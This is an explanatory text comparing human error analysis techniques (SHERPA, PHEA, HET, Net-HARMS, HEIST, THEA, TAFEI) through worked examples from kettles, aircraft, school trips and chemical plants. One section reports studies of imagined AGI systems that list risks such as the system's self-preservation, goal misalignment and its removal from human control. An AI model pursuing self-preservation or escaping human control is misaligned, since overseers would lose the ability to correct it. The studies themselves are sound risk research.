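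All of Stanton's remedies are changes to the equipment, which makes sense for a household product because the manufacturer can redesign the recorder but can't train everyone who buys one. An employer has more options. For the operator who does not attend the chlorine tanker, Embrey suggests a work schedule that leaves enough time, training on what could happen, and a repeat of the alarm in a second area. He also suggests an automatic device that stops the loading if nobody acknowledges the alarm. Unlike the training, this device works even when the operator has forgotten what they learned.

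Embrey proposes remedies only for errors that have significant consequences and that people are unlikely to recover from. In SHERPA, the analyst proposes a remedy for every credible error, however minor. Embrey's rule would cut the 21 errors in Stanton's table to the 11 that are critical and have no recovery. But it could leave out inserting the cassette the wrong way round, because the user notices that error immediately, even though the damage remains.

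A remedy can also create new errors, and SHERPA has no column for them. Stanton suggests letting the user set the recording time on an analogue clock dial, but eight in the morning and eight in the evening look the same on an ordinary twelve-hour dial. With the channel keypad, a user could type the wrong number. To find these errors, the analyst has to revise the task breakdown and apply the error modes again to the steps that changed.

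The remedies also tend to preserve the existing task, because each responds to an error at a particular step. Salmon and colleagues acknowledge that the video recorder analysis does not consider radically different designs, such as one that removes the need to programme the recorder.

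## Other error lists: planning errors, cockpit tasks and networks of tasks

SHERPA's error modes apply to single steps at the bottom of a task breakdown, so an analyst can work through all of them and still miss a mistake about which plan to follow. SHERPA also gives no rule for when a control is too risky to accept, and no help in tracing one person's mistake into a colleague's work. Other lists cover these gaps. Predictive Human Error Analysis (PHEA), from the chemical industry, includes errors in plans. The Human Error Template (HET), made for aircraft cockpits, has the analyst pass or fail each control. Net-HARMS extends the search from one person's steps to the connected tasks of a whole organisation.

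### Plan errors in PHEA

The Centre for Chemical Process Safety included PHEA in its 1994 guidelines on human error. *State of science*, a 2021 review of human error research by Read, Shorrock and colleagues, lists the centre's technique as SPEAR (Systems for Predicting Human Error and Recovery) and describes its theory as similar to SHERPA's.

The error modes are nearly identical too. PHEA has the same 24 modes in the same five classes, with "transmission" in place of "information communication". Its retrieval class explicitly includes recall from memory, so an operator who misremembers a pressure limit has made a retrieval error. The real addition is a sixth class, for plans:

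| Code | Plan error | Example in the kitchen | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Plan preconditions ignored | Switching on a kettle with no water in it | Opening a vessel for cleaning before anyone has drained it |
| P2 | Incorrect plan executed | Putting an electric kettle on the hob, as if it were a stove-top one | Following the shutdown procedure for the reactor next door |

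The guidelines list only these two modes. An analyst could reasonably add more, because neither clearly covers a person who chooses the right plan but carries out its parts in the wrong order.

"Incorrect plan executed" also has two possible meanings. The person may have used a good plan that was meant for a different job, as in the table, or faithfully followed a plan that was wrong from the start, such as the one in the kettle breakdown, which lacks an instruction to wait for the water to boil. Clearer labels would help with the first problem, but only rewriting the procedure would solve the second. A reviewer of an AI-generated plan needs the second meaning in particular, because nobody has yet established that the plan is sound.

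The guidelines describe three kinds of analysis. In preconditioned plan analysis, the analyst looks for errors in planning the task or in ensuring that the right conditions hold before it begins. In embedded plan analysis, the analyst looks for errors in following the rules inside the HTA, such as ignoring a condition that says when to do a step. Task element analysis covers the individual steps, much as SHERPA does. Embedded plan analysis would have found an error missing from Stanton's video recorder table, in which the user sees that the clock is wrong but doesn't correct it. However, the guidelines explain only task element analysis in detail, leaving the analyst with little instruction on the other two.

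Adding the plan modes takes little extra work. The kettle task has four plans, so the two modes add eight candidates to the 122 that SHERPA's list produces.

PHEA analysts also save work by examining only the steps where an error would carry a high risk, unless the whole task is highly critical. They then take the steps in groups and drop any class of error that doesn't apply to a group. If a group of steps involves no communication, for example, they drop the transmission modes. Before going through the modes, they also assess conditions such as time pressure, poor procedures and badly designed displays, to judge which errors are credible. However, the analyst has to decide which steps are risky before listing what could go wrong at them, so a step that looks harmless may never be examined closely.

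The guidelines' example involves an industrial controller, a device that holds a quantity such as temperature at a target called the set point. At step 1.1, the operator changes the set point to the measured value. The analyst predicts that the operator might leave the set point unchanged, change it on the wrong controller, or set the right controller to the wrong value. After any of these errors, the system may run at the wrong set point, which is a moderate hazard. All three can be recovered at step 1.2, where the variable changes noticeably.

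The shared recovery entry is doubtful for the wrong-controller error, because an operator who changes the set point on a neighbouring controller affects a different variable and may not be watching it. The listed remedies do differ, with clearer labels for the wrong controller and an added check for the other two errors.

### Twelve modes for the cockpit

HET's developers chose its modes from existing error identification methods and a study of pilots' errors. Read and colleagues count twelve modes, which the table compares with SHERPA's:

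| HET mode | Nearest SHERPA mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to execute | A8, and the omissions in other classes | The pilot does not lower the landing gear |
| Task execution incomplete | A9 | The pilot enters three digits of a four-digit identification code |
| Task executed in the wrong direction | A3 | The pilot turns the speed up instead of down |
| Wrong task executed | A7 or A10 | The pilot changes the altitude when the step is to change the speed |
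| Task repeated | None | The pilot presses an on/off button twice |
| Task executed on the wrong interface element | A6 | The pilot moves the landing gear switch instead of the flap switch |
| Task executed too early | A2 | The pilot lowers the flaps while flying too fast for them |
| Task executed too late | A2 | The pilot lowers the landing gear moments before touchdown |
| Task executed too much | A4 | The pilot turns the heading knob past the intended heading |
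| Task executed too little | A4 | The pilot stops the heading knob short of the intended heading |
| Misread information | R2 | The pilot reads 160 knots as 190 |
| Other | None | Anything that the analyst notices and cannot place above |

The list includes "task repeated", which has no close equivalent in SHERPA. An analyst using SHERPA might record a repeated action as "operation too much" (A4), but that description doesn't fit an on/off button. If the pilot presses the right button twice, the second press cancels the first and the function stays off.

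HET analysts try all twelve modes on every step instead of first sorting the steps into classes. This would give 156 candidates for the thirteen steps of the kettle task, compared with SHERPA's 122. But analysts don't have to decide whether setting a timer is an action or a communication, the question that made some of Stanton's video recorder codes debatable. HET's shorter list is less specific for some kinds of work. It has no separate mode for communication errors, so if a pilot read the wrong altitude back to an air traffic controller, the analyst would have to use "wrong task executed" or "other".

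For each credible error, the analyst describes what the pilot would do and what would follow, then rates its likelihood and criticality as low, medium or high. If both ratings are high, the part of the interface involved in that step fails and is not suitable for certification. Otherwise it passes.

The identical wheel and flap switches on the wartime bombers would have failed this test, because the error was common and destructive. The controls Chapanis reshaped would have passed only because they made the error less likely, since it would have done just as much damage if somebody still made it.

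The rule gives a certifier a decision instead of a long table, but it is lenient. Likelihood and criticality each have three levels, and only one of the nine combinations is a fail. A control that could lead a pilot to destroy the aircraft passes if the analyst rates the likelihood as medium. Two analysts who disagree only about whether the likelihood is medium or high could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same control. A stricter certifier could also fail any highly critical error that nobody is likely to notice in time, but HET has no rating for recovery.

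### The objection to looking for one person's error

Each row of a SHERPA, PHEA or HET table describes one mistake by one person. Read and colleagues object that accidents in complex organisations come from the way many people and machines interact, and that a search for individual mistakes can't capture this. They reviewed the error methods described in a 2013 handbook and found that none takes what they call a systems perspective.

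Read and colleagues contrast the systems view of error with three others. In the mechanistic view, a person is like a component whose failure rate an engineer can calculate. In the individual view, accidents happen because some people behave badly. In the interactionist view, error still causes the accident, but working conditions and the organisation contribute. In the systems view, the object of study is the whole system, including regulators and companies outside the organisation where the accident happened. Engineers can take a jumbo jet apart, study the pieces and put it back together. Read and colleagues argue that nobody can do this with a system that includes people, because people adapt to each other and to changing pressures, and each sees only part of what is going on.

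They argue that error methods almost always study pilots, drivers and control room operators, although managers, designers and regulators make mistakes too. Frontline workers have written procedures, so an analyst can easily see when they depart from them. A manager who can't afford more staff seems to be making a trade-off, and the harm may come years later, after many other decisions. Blaming an individual also suits an organisation, which can then leave its own structure and culture unchanged.

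Another argument is that investigators often stop at "human error" when they should keep looking. The US road safety agency assigns 94 per cent of crashes to the driver, and people have repeated the figure as a claim that human error causes 94 per cent of serious accidents. If an investigator stops there, the obvious remedies are retraining and stricter rules. James Reason, a psychologist known for his work on accidents, compared such remedies to swatting mosquitoes instead of draining the swamp where they breed.

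The most radical argument is that an accident can happen with no underlying error. Everyone may do their job normally, making small adjustments to save time or effort, while the system as a whole drifts past the limit of safe operation. Read and colleagues illustrate this with a comment by Johnston and Harris on the Boeing 737 Max. Johnston and Harris pointed out that nobody at Boeing wanted to trade lives for profit, and that organisations can carry out decisions that none of their members wants.

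The argument about blame applies less to error prediction than to accident investigation, because analysts who predict errors usually propose changes to equipment, and SHERPA's remedy column has a heading for organisational changes. The complaints about who gets studied and about accidents without errors are harder to answer. Better remedies don't help if the analyst never examined the manager's decision or had no error mode to describe it. Read and colleagues themselves credit error methods with helping people learn from near misses and design better interfaces.

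### Net-HARMS and the second search

The Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS) was published in 2018, too late to be included in the handbook that Read and colleagues used to choose methods for their review. Paul Salmon, one of the review's four contributors, designed Net-HARMS with Dallat and Goode. It identifies risks across a whole work system, along with emergent risks, which arise when risks in different parts of the system interact.

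Dallat was particularly interested in outdoor activities led by schools and other organisations. Dallat's slides on this work, *Beyond likelihood and consequence*, quote a Tasmanian coroner who in 2011 called the risk assessment for a school excursion "informal, ad hoc and seriously inadequate". The school had not substantively analysed swimming at the site.

The analyst begins with an HTA, as in SHERPA, but the breakdown covers the work of everyone involved, including planners and managers. The analyst then turns the main tasks into a network by drawing a line between any two that affect each other. Net-HARMS has ten modes, adapted from SHERPA's. The examples below come from an invented school trip to swim in a river:

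| Group | Mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Task mistimed | Staff inspect the river a month before the trip |
| | Task omitted | Nobody inspects the river |
| | Task completed inadequately | Staff look at the bank but not the current |
| | Inadequate task object | The rescue line is too short |
| | Inappropriate task | Staff practise a fire drill instead of a water rescue |
| Communication | Information not communicated | The school never asks parents whether their children can swim |
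| | Wrong information communicated | A parent says that a non-swimmer can swim |
| | Inadequate information communicated | The form records "can swim" but not how far |
| | Communication mistimed | The forms come back after the school has booked the staff |
| Environment | Adverse environmental conditions | Heavy rain raises the river |

The list is shorter than SHERPA's because the tasks are broader. "Inspect the river" takes an afternoon, and an analyst would still have to break it down and use a finer list to find which gauge somebody might misread. The environmental mode, which describes a hazard that nobody caused, has no counterpart in SHERPA or HET.

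In the first search, the analyst applies the ten modes to each task and records the consequences. In the second, the analyst follows each credible failure along the lines of the network and applies the modes again to every linked task, asking how the first failure could make the next task go wrong. Suppose the school's form records only whether a child can swim:

| Linked task | What the incomplete form leads to | Mode |
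|---|---|---|
| Decide how many staff to send | The office sends one adult, enough for a group of confident swimmers | Task completed inadequately |
| Brief the staff | The office tells the teacher that everyone can swim | Wrong information communicated |
| Watch the swimmers | The teacher lets weak swimmers into deep water | Task completed inadequately |

An analyst who applied SHERPA only to the teacher's work could predict the last failure as an incomplete check and might suggest that the teacher watch more carefully. In the network, that failure leads back to the form, which the school can easily correct before anyone travels. The network also shows that the teacher could carry out the briefing perfectly and still put children at risk, because the briefing was wrong.

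The second search quickly becomes large. Five tasks and ten modes give 50 candidates in the first search. If the analyst kept 15 of them and each task had links to two others, the second search would add 300 candidates while going only one link further. Following the form all the way to the riverbank would mean searching more links still.

Dallat and colleagues compared the risks Net-HARMS predicted in a case study with accident data from the same field, and report that it could identify almost all the risks that featured in the accidents. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only hits. A long list of general risks can match most accidents while also containing many risks that never cause one.

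A later test had weaker results for people working alone. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode compared participants' analyses with one that Dallat and Salmon had prepared and subject matter experts had reviewed. Individual participants performed poorly, but the results improved significantly when the researchers pooled the analyses. The test measured how closely newcomers agreed with the method's developers, because it used an expert's list rather than a record of accidents as the standard. The experts also judged that some of the participants' false alarms might be credible risks, which suggests that the developers' list was incomplete. The improvement from pooling suggests that several people should do the analysis separately and then combine their results.

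Net-HARMS largely answers the complaint about frontline workers, provided that the analyst includes managers' tasks in the network. It also deals with some interactions, which its second search is designed to find. It does less for accidents without errors because, apart from the environmental mode, every item on its list describes a task or message that is late, missing, wrong or inadequate. Suppose that the school merges two classes to save money, the activity centre sends one guide because its groups are usually small, and the teacher accepts the arrangement because it has always worked. Together these decisions leave one guide in charge of 50 children, but each is normal, so the analyst has nothing to mark as a failure. The analyst would find the risk only by calling one of the decisions inadequate, which is easier to do after an accident than before it.

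The network also shows the work at only one moment. Read and colleagues describe a model by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen in which people under pressure to be efficient and save effort gradually change how they work, until they approach the boundary of acceptable performance. An analyst could redraw the network every year to follow such changes, but the method has no mode for a task that is slowly turning into a different one.

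### Broken links in imagined AI systems

Salmon's group has also looked for risks in advanced AI systems that do not exist yet. Two such studies used a related technique, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), instead of Net-HARMS. EAST describes a system as three networks: the tasks, the people and machines that carry them out (the social network), and the information they use. In the "broken links" version, the analyst removes one link at a time from the task or social network and asks what would happen if the information it carries never arrived.

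McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, applied it to an imagined artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with a broad range of abilities like a person's. The system, called MILTON, manages the roads in one Australian state around 2050. It controls driverless vehicles, signs and cameras, and a team of technicians monitors it. Ordinary cars are still on the road. The task network includes the work of road users, police, local government and vehicle manufacturers.

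One of the broken links runs from monitoring the roads to managing public relations. If the information doesn't get through, the public might hear that a road is open when it is closed. Another is between MILTON and its fleet of driverless vehicles. In total, McLean and colleagues identified 363 risks to safety, efficiency, the environment and the economy. They also found risks outside those goals, including the system's self-preservation and its removal from human control.

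The number 363 is a poor measure of how dangerous such a system would be, because it depends on how many links the researchers drew. They held three online workshops to imagine the system, and then six of them drew up the networks in two days, using published research, their own experience and a model of today's Australian road system. The same group therefore designed the system and predicted its failures, and nobody can compare the predictions with real events. The study's more useful result is that the analysts could treat software and people in the same way, because a link breaks whether a police officer or a program fails to pass on a message.

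In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues studied an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI. They used the broken-links method and a related one that breaks the nodes in a diagram of the system instead of the links. They sorted the risks into five groups: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Only the first resembles the errors on SHERPA's list. A system that carried out every step correctly in pursuit of the wrong goal would show none of SHERPA's 24 error modes.

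Breaking a link represents only one kind of failure, in which information never arrives. A traffic system can also receive a message that is wrong, incomplete or late, as when a sensor reports that a road is clear but a lorry has blocked it. Net-HARMS has a separate mode for each of these problems, so an analyst could apply its ten modes to the links that the broken links method removes.

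## HEIST and THEA: finding errors by asking questions

Analysts using HEIST or THEA ask questions about the person's situation, such as whether anything will remind the person to begin, and work out the possible errors from the answers. With SHERPA, PHEA or HET, they start from a list of errors and decide which ones could happen at each step. Some of the HEIST and THEA questions are about how the person notices a problem, works out its cause and decides what to do before touching a control. SHERPA's list barely covers these stages.

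### HEIST's eight tables

Barry Kirwan published HEIST in 1994 for the nuclear power and chemical industries. Its questions fill eight tables, one for each stage between noticing a signal and carrying out a procedure. The examples below, about a driver whose engine is overheating, are illustrations and not Kirwan's own:

| Stage | What the person does | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Activation or detection | Notices that something needs attention | The driver does not see the warning light |
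| Observation or data collection | Gathers information | The driver looks at the fuel gauge but not the temperature gauge |
| Identification of system state | Works out what condition the system is in | The driver thinks that the oil is low, when it is the coolant |
| Interpretation | Works out what that condition means | The driver does not realise that the engine could soon be ruined |
| Evaluation | Weighs up the possible outcomes | The driver decides that being late would be worse than a repair bill |
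| Goal selection or task definition | Decides what to achieve | The driver tries to get home instead of protecting the engine |
| Procedure selection | Chooses a way to achieve it | The driver decides to open the radiator cap while it is hot |
| Procedure execution | Carries out the procedure | The driver pours coolant into the bottle for the windscreen washers |

Kirwan based the tables on Jens Rasmussen's distinction between three levels of behaviour. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen describes skill-based behaviour as smooth action without conscious attention, such as riding a bicycle, and rule-based behaviour as following a stored rule or procedure, such as a recipe. People use knowledge-based behaviour when no rule fits an unfamiliar situation, setting an explicit goal and working out a plan from their understanding of the system.

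A person doesn't always go through all eight stages. A driver who has seen the warning light before may go straight from noticing it to pulling over, while one who hasn't has to work through the stages in between.

### From a question to a remedy

The analyst begins with an HTA, as in SHERPA, and assigns each bottom-level step to one or more of the eight stages. The analyst then asks every question in the matching table and judges whether the error it describes is credible. Salmon and colleagues reproduce four rows from the table for procedure execution, shortened here:

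| Code | Question | Error mode | Possible causes | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET1 | Could the operator fail to act in time? | Action omitted | Too little time, a poor sense of time, poor crew coordination, confusion about where things are | Training, practice as a team, emergency procedures, better equipment design |
| PET2 | Could the operator carry out the task too early? | Action too early | A poor sense of time, poor crew coordination | Training, cues, displays that show the time, supervision |
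| PEP1 | Could the operator do the task inadequately? | Poor quality, wrong action or omission | Misperception, memory failure, a misleading prompt, random variation | Training, better equipment and procedures, prompt feedback, supervision |
| PEP2 | Could the operator lose their place or forget an item? | Omission or poor quality | Memory failure, interruption, a lapse in vigilance, a missing cue | Procedures with built-in checks, designs that tolerate errors, good feedback |

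Suppose an operator must wait ten minutes after switching off a heater before opening a drain valve. The analyst asks PET2, decides that the operator could open the valve too early, and copies the error mode from the row, which also lists two possible causes. A timer on the panel would help if the operator might misjudge ten minutes, while the crew needs to practise together if a colleague might give the signal too soon. The analyst has to work out the consequence separately, because it depends on what is in the vessel.

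HEIST keeps the psychological mechanism that SHERPA's developers dropped, and it lets analysts choose causes from a short list instead of thinking of their own. Its rows are not always precise, though. For example, the error mode for PET1 is an omission, but an operator who acts two minutes late has not omitted the action. SHERPA and HET both have a mode that fits a late action better.

The last letter of each code appears to stand for the performance shaping factor behind the question, meaning the condition that makes the error more likely. HEIST has six of these factors. Kirwan later wrote questions on the same six for HERA (the Human Error and Recovery Assessment framework), a larger set of methods that includes HEIST, and these show what each factor covers:

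| Letter | Factor | A HERA question about it | Errors that the answer may point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Time | Is there more than enough time? | Acting too late |
| I | Interface | Does a clear and compelling alarm or cue mark the start? | Omission, failure to detect |
| E | Training and experience | Have operators trained for this task in the past year? | Omission, acting too late or too early |
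| P | Procedures | Does the task need procedures? | Rule violation, wrong order, omission, poor quality |
| O | Task organisation | Are there enough people to do the task and check for errors? | Acting too late, wrong order, omission, poor quality |
| C | Task complexity | Is the task complex or new? | Omission, substituting one action for another |

The US Federal Railroad Administration uses the acronym HEIST for a different tool, the Human Error Investigation Software Tool. Railway investigators run it on a tablet or Windows computer to look for the causes of past accidents and near misses.

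### Dialling an airspeed on an Airbus A320

Salmon and colleagues illustrate HEIST with an automatic landing of an Airbus A320 at New Orleans. At step 3.2.2, the pilot turns the speed knob until the display shows 190 knots. This is procedure execution, and two of the questions in that table lead to credible errors:

| Code | Error mode | What the pilot does | Consequence | Possible causes | Suggested remedies |
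|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3 | Action on wrong object | Turns another knob, such as the one for heading | The speed stays the same and the aircraft turns to the heading entered | Confusion about the layout, mistaking one control for another, matching by similarity | Ergonomic design of controls and displays, training, clear labelling |
| PEP4 | Wrong action | Enters the wrong speed | The aircraft changes to the wrong speed | Matching by similarity, failure to recognise something, a habit taking over, misperception, an unrelated action intruding | Training, procedures with checks, prompt feedback |

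The first error is especially awkward because 190 is a valid entry on both controls, so the number itself wouldn't look wrong. A pilot who turns the heading knob to 190 sends the aircraft almost due south without slowing it down.

The code PEP3 suggests a problem with procedures, but the causes and two of the three remedies concern the controls. An analyst who searched for codes with an "I" to find all the interface problems would miss this one.

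The list of causes is also less useful here than it was for the drain valve. The analysis gives five possible causes for entering the wrong speed without identifying the most likely one, which leaves the choice of remedy open. A pilot who misread the instruction needs a clearer instruction, whereas one who dialled the usual speed out of habit needs something to interrupt the habit.

Salmon and colleagues criticise HEIST's suggested remedies as too generic to be of much use, and give "ergonomic design of equipment" as an example. Chapanis's wheel-shaped landing-gear knob was ergonomic design, but that phrase wouldn't have helped anyone invent it. HEIST also lets analysts propose their own remedies, which they would usually need to do.

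Kirwan's method includes a note on whether the operator could recover from each error, but the published extract has no column for it. In another analysis of the same landing, which used the HAZOP guidewords, the recovery point for turning the wrong knob is step 3.4.2, when the pilot sets the next speed. The pilot has an earlier chance to notice the error at step 3.4.1, when checking the current airspeed, which would show that the aircraft had not slowed down but not that it had turned.

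### THEA and the stages of an action

THEA (the Technique for Human Error Assessment) came from the University of York. Pocock, Harrison and colleagues presented it in *THEA* (2001) at a conference on human-computer interaction. Fields, Harrison and Wright wrote an earlier guide, also titled *THEA*, for engineers with no background in psychology. They want engineers to look for errors while a design is still easy to change, and they don't try to calculate probabilities.

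They organise their 18 questions around a model by the psychologist Donald Norman. In this model, a person forms a goal, makes a plan, acts, and then perceives and evaluates the effect, which may lead to a new goal. Something can go wrong at each stage:

| Stage | One of the questions | Possible error | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | G1: Does anything trigger the goal? | The person forgets it | Carrying a letter past the postbox all week |
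| Plans | P3: Is there a similar plan that the person uses more often? | The person follows the familiar plan | Taking the road to work on a Saturday |
| Actions | A3: Does the right action depend on the current mode? | The person does the right thing in the wrong mode | Typing a password with the capitals lock on |
| Perception and evaluation | I2: Can the person see the effect immediately? | The person repeats the action | Ordering twice because the web page was slow to respond |

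Before asking the questions, the analyst describes a specific scenario: who is involved, what equipment they have, what happens, and how events might go differently. Fields and colleagues argue that designers find it easier to judge how people will behave in a concrete situation than in the abstract.

One of their scenarios concerns a proposed two-pilot flight deck that would replace a design with a flight engineer as well. The aircraft is 200 feet above the sea, photographing a fishing boat, with one of its four engines off to save fuel. It hits a flock of birds and loses two more engines. The pilots must stay in the air on one working engine, restart the idle one, and deal with fires and failures in the other two.

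Fields and colleagues applied question G1 to this scenario and found that some goals had only a weak trigger. When the crew switch the display to the shutdown of engine 4, it stops showing the remaining clean-up tasks for engine 3, so the crew might forget them or do them late. An analyst using SHERPA could also have predicted that the crew would omit the clean-up. Asking what triggers the goal shows why they might omit it, and a designer could respond by keeping unfinished tasks on the screen.

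They also asked G3, which is about conflicting goals. The pilot who is flying wants more power while the other pilot is shutting engines down, and they may agree on what to do too late. SHERPA has no error mode for this conflict. Fields and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear what people will do when goals conflict, and they suggest treating the conflict itself as the problem to solve.

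### The recorder setting that a user could skip

Salmon and colleagues reproduce a THEA analysis of a video recorder, a different machine from the one in Stanton's SHERPA example. In the scenario, it is Sunday, and the user wants to record a programme on Channel 3 from six to seven o'clock on three consecutive Monday evenings. The user has never programmed this recorder and has no handbook. The analysis covers only setting the date with a remote control.

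Question G4 is whether the user can achieve the goal without achieving all its sub-goals. Fields and colleagues give the example of a photocopier that lets people make their copies and leave without taking back their card. The recorder has a similar weakness. The date screen also has a setting for daily or weekly recording, but if the user presses the right cursor key after entering the date, the recorder moves on to the start time and the user can no longer reach that setting. The recorder would then presumably tape only the first of the three Mondays.

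The proposed remedy is an interlock, a mechanism that prevents certain sequences of actions. Here it would stop the user from moving on without choosing daily or weekly. Fields and colleagues would probably call it a lock-in, their term for a design that stops people from skipping a step. Their example is a cash machine that doesn't release the money until the customer has taken the card.

This finding depended on asking about the goal. The published task breakdown has five steps: enter the programme number, enter the date, enter the start and stop times, leave the programming mode, and put the recorder on standby. None covers the weekly setting, so an analyst applying SHERPA's list to those steps would have had no weekly-setting step to mark as omitted. A reviewer could also ask G4 of an AI-generated plan, where a missing step is just as easy to overlook.

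The analyst still needed to know the recorder well, because the question contains no hint about a weekly setting. Someone who had the task breakdown but not the screens could have asked G4 and found nothing.

### Diagnosis, goals and the cost of asking

The strongest reason for asking questions about diagnosis comes from the Three Mile Island accident. Rasmussen quotes two operators' testimony to the US Congress. One, Frederick, had taken a high gauge reading to mean that the system held too much water, when the reactor was losing water through a valve stuck open. He explained that he interpreted the gauge using the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents the designers had anticipated. The other, Faust, said that the crew were still trying to find the right procedure, and that nobody had written one for what was happening.

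Frederick read the gauge correctly, so none of SHERPA's retrieval errors describes his mistake. An operator who then followed the wrong procedure perfectly would not have made an action error either. HEIST has separate tables for identifying the state of the system, interpreting it and choosing a procedure, so an analyst could have asked about the operators' reasoning at each stage.

It is less certain that the answers would have helped. Almost anyone could misinterpret a gauge in an unfamiliar emergency, so an analyst would answer "yes" without learning much. A useful answer would have to identify the specific mistake, which was failing to see that a high reading could mean a leak. An analyst who relied on the designers' list of possible accidents would have missed that possibility, as the operators did.

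The questions about diagnosis also rarely apply to routine work. The part of the A320 analysis that prepares the aircraft for landing has 17 bottom-level steps, all of them checks or control settings. An analyst could cover them with the tables for data collection and procedure execution and rarely need the other six. This may partly explain why participants who used HEIST on this landing made less accurate predictions than any of the three groups that used other techniques.

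According to Salmon and colleagues, those participants needed an average of 90 minutes of training and then 110 minutes for the analysis. Newcomers to SHERPA needed longer for the car radio-cassette player, but the tasks were different, so the times don't show that HEIST is quicker. Salmon and colleagues call HEIST very time-consuming and many of its questions repetitive. They accept Kirwan's suggestion that a single analyst could use it without being an expert on the system, but they think the analyst should be a specialist in human factors or psychology. That is understandable, since HEIST lists error causes such as "topographic misorientation".

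For THEA they found no published figures for how long it takes and no evidence of how accurate its predictions are. The recorder example gives some idea of the effort. The analyst answered all 20 questions in that version of the list for the single task of entering a date. Four answers revealed a problem, and three of those led to the same suggestion, that the recorder should fill in today's date instead of leaving the field blank.

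The answers are also hard to scan. A "yes" is good for G1, because something triggers the goal, but bad for G3, because goals conflict. The recorder analysis gives "no" for G4, presumably because the weekly recording would fail without the setting. But the user can finish entering the date without it, so "yes" would have been equally reasonable. An analyst needs to write down the reason for each answer, because ticks alone would be meaningless.

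Salmon and colleagues prefer HEIST's approach to THEA's because each HEIST question leads to a named error mode, while an analyst using THEA may be unsure what kind of error to expect. This is a little unfair to the York guide, which includes seven keywords for errors, such as omission, repetition and substitution. However, the guide has question marks in place of examples for five of the seven.

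Kirwan came to think that no single technique was enough. After reviewing 38 techniques in 1998, he proposed HERA, in which a team goes through nine overlapping sets of checks. HERA has 12 questions about goals, 12 about plans and 14 about psychological mechanisms. The team then uses HEIST to catch errors the other checks missed, and finishes with the HAZOP guidewords.

HERA lists ten plan errors, compared with PHEA's two. They include carrying out a plan in the wrong order, and there are separate entries for a wrong plan and an inadequate one, which PHEA combines as "incorrect plan executed". HERA also lists seven goal errors, including having no goal, having too many and having conflicting goals. By 2003 nobody had used HERA on a real system, and Salmon and colleagues doubted that such a large framework would find more errors than SHERPA or HET.

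Fields and colleagues warn that asking every THEA question about every goal and action would be long and repetitive. The kettle task has 17 goals and steps across all levels, which makes 306 questions. They offer a quicker method, in which the analyst asks the 18 questions once about the whole scenario and then looks closely only at the parts where the answers suggest a problem. The risk is that the analyst misses one awkward step because the answer to a question such as A1, about actions that are difficult to carry out, is reassuring for the task as a whole.

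## TAFEI: finding errors from the states of a device

An analyst using SHERPA, HET or HEIST looks at the device mainly to judge whether an error is credible. With TAFEI, the analyst describes the device as carefully as the person's task and looks for errors among the transitions between the device's states. Baber and Stanton say in *Task Analysis for Error Identification* that they first presented the technique in 1991. They have used it on kettles, video recorders, ticket machines and road-cleaning vehicles.

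### From a task analysis to a transition matrix

The analyst chooses one goal, such as boiling water, and breaks down the task, usually with an HTA. Any description of the person's actions would work, but Baber and Stanton prefer HTA because it describes goals and plans.

The analyst next draws a state-space diagram, which shows the states that the device passes through on the way to the goal. Beside each state, the analyst lists what the device is "waiting for", meaning the actions or events that would take it to another state. For example, after a customer puts a card into a cash machine, the machine is waiting for the PIN. An analyst can draw the diagram from the product's handbook, although Baber and Stanton think it is better to ask the designers.

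The analyst then combines the two descriptions by labelling each move on the diagram with the part of the task that causes it, or with the letter M if the machine makes the move by itself. Baber and Stanton find that this often leads them to correct both descriptions.

In the transition matrix, every state has a row and a column, and each cell stands for a move from the row's state to the column's state. The analyst enters a dash if the move can't happen, an L (legal) if it can happen and takes the person towards the goal, and an I (illegal) if it can happen but leads away from the goal. The analyst then looks for a redesign that would make each illegal move impossible.

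Baber and Stanton point out in *Task Analysis for Error Identification* (the book chapter, not their article of the same title) that the label "illegal" depends on the person's goal and not on the product. It has nothing to do with breaking rules. Asking a cash machine for a balance is illegal if the customer wants cash, but legal if they want the balance.

### The electric kettle in 49 cells

Stanton and Baber's standard example, in their TAFEI chapter for the review by Salmon and colleagues, is a simple electric kettle that the user must switch off by hand. It uses the kettle task analysis described earlier. The kettle has seven states: empty, filled, on, heating, boiling, off and pouring. The user causes four of the moves between them by filling the kettle, switching it on, switching it off and pouring. The other two, from on to heating and from heating to boiling, happen without the user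 and are marked M. Task 3, checking the water, doesn't appear on the diagram because looking at a kettle doesn't change its state.

In the matrix below, L is a legal move, a dash is an impossible one, and the letters A to G are the illegal moves:

| From / to | Empty | Filled | On | Heating | Boiling | Off | Pouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | L | A | – | – | – | B |
| Filled | | – | L | – | – | – | C |
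| On | | | – | L | – | – | D |
| Heating | | | | | L | – | E |
| Boiling | | | | | F | L | G |
| Off | | | | | | | L |
| Pouring | | | | | | | |

Of the 49 cells, six are legal, seven are illegal and 12 are impossible. Stanton and Baber left the other 24 blank, including all 21 moves back to an earlier state. They describe the illegal moves as follows:

| Error | Move | What the user does | Suggested remedy |
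|---|---|---|---|
| A | Empty to on | Switches on an empty kettle | Transparent walls, a link to the water supply, or both |
| B | Empty to pouring | Tries to pour from an empty kettle | Same as for A |
| C | Filled to pouring | Pours cold water | Constant hot water, or a kettle that heats automatically when the user puts it on its base |
| D | On to pouring | Pours before the water has boiled | Indicator showing the water temperature |
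| E | Heating to pouring | Pours before the water has boiled | Same as for D |
| F | Boiling to boiling | Does not switch off the boiling kettle | Automatic cut-off |
| G | Boiling to pouring | Pours before switching the kettle off | Automatic cut-off |

Some of these remedies don't make the error impossible. Transparent walls let the user see that the kettle is empty, but the user can still switch it on, and a temperature indicator doesn't stop anyone from pouring cold water. A permanent link to the water supply or an automatic cut-off comes closer to eliminating the move. Baber and Stanton accept clear signals as a fallback where designers can't eliminate a move. These remedies are only illustrations, and a manufacturer would still have to check their cost and feasibility.

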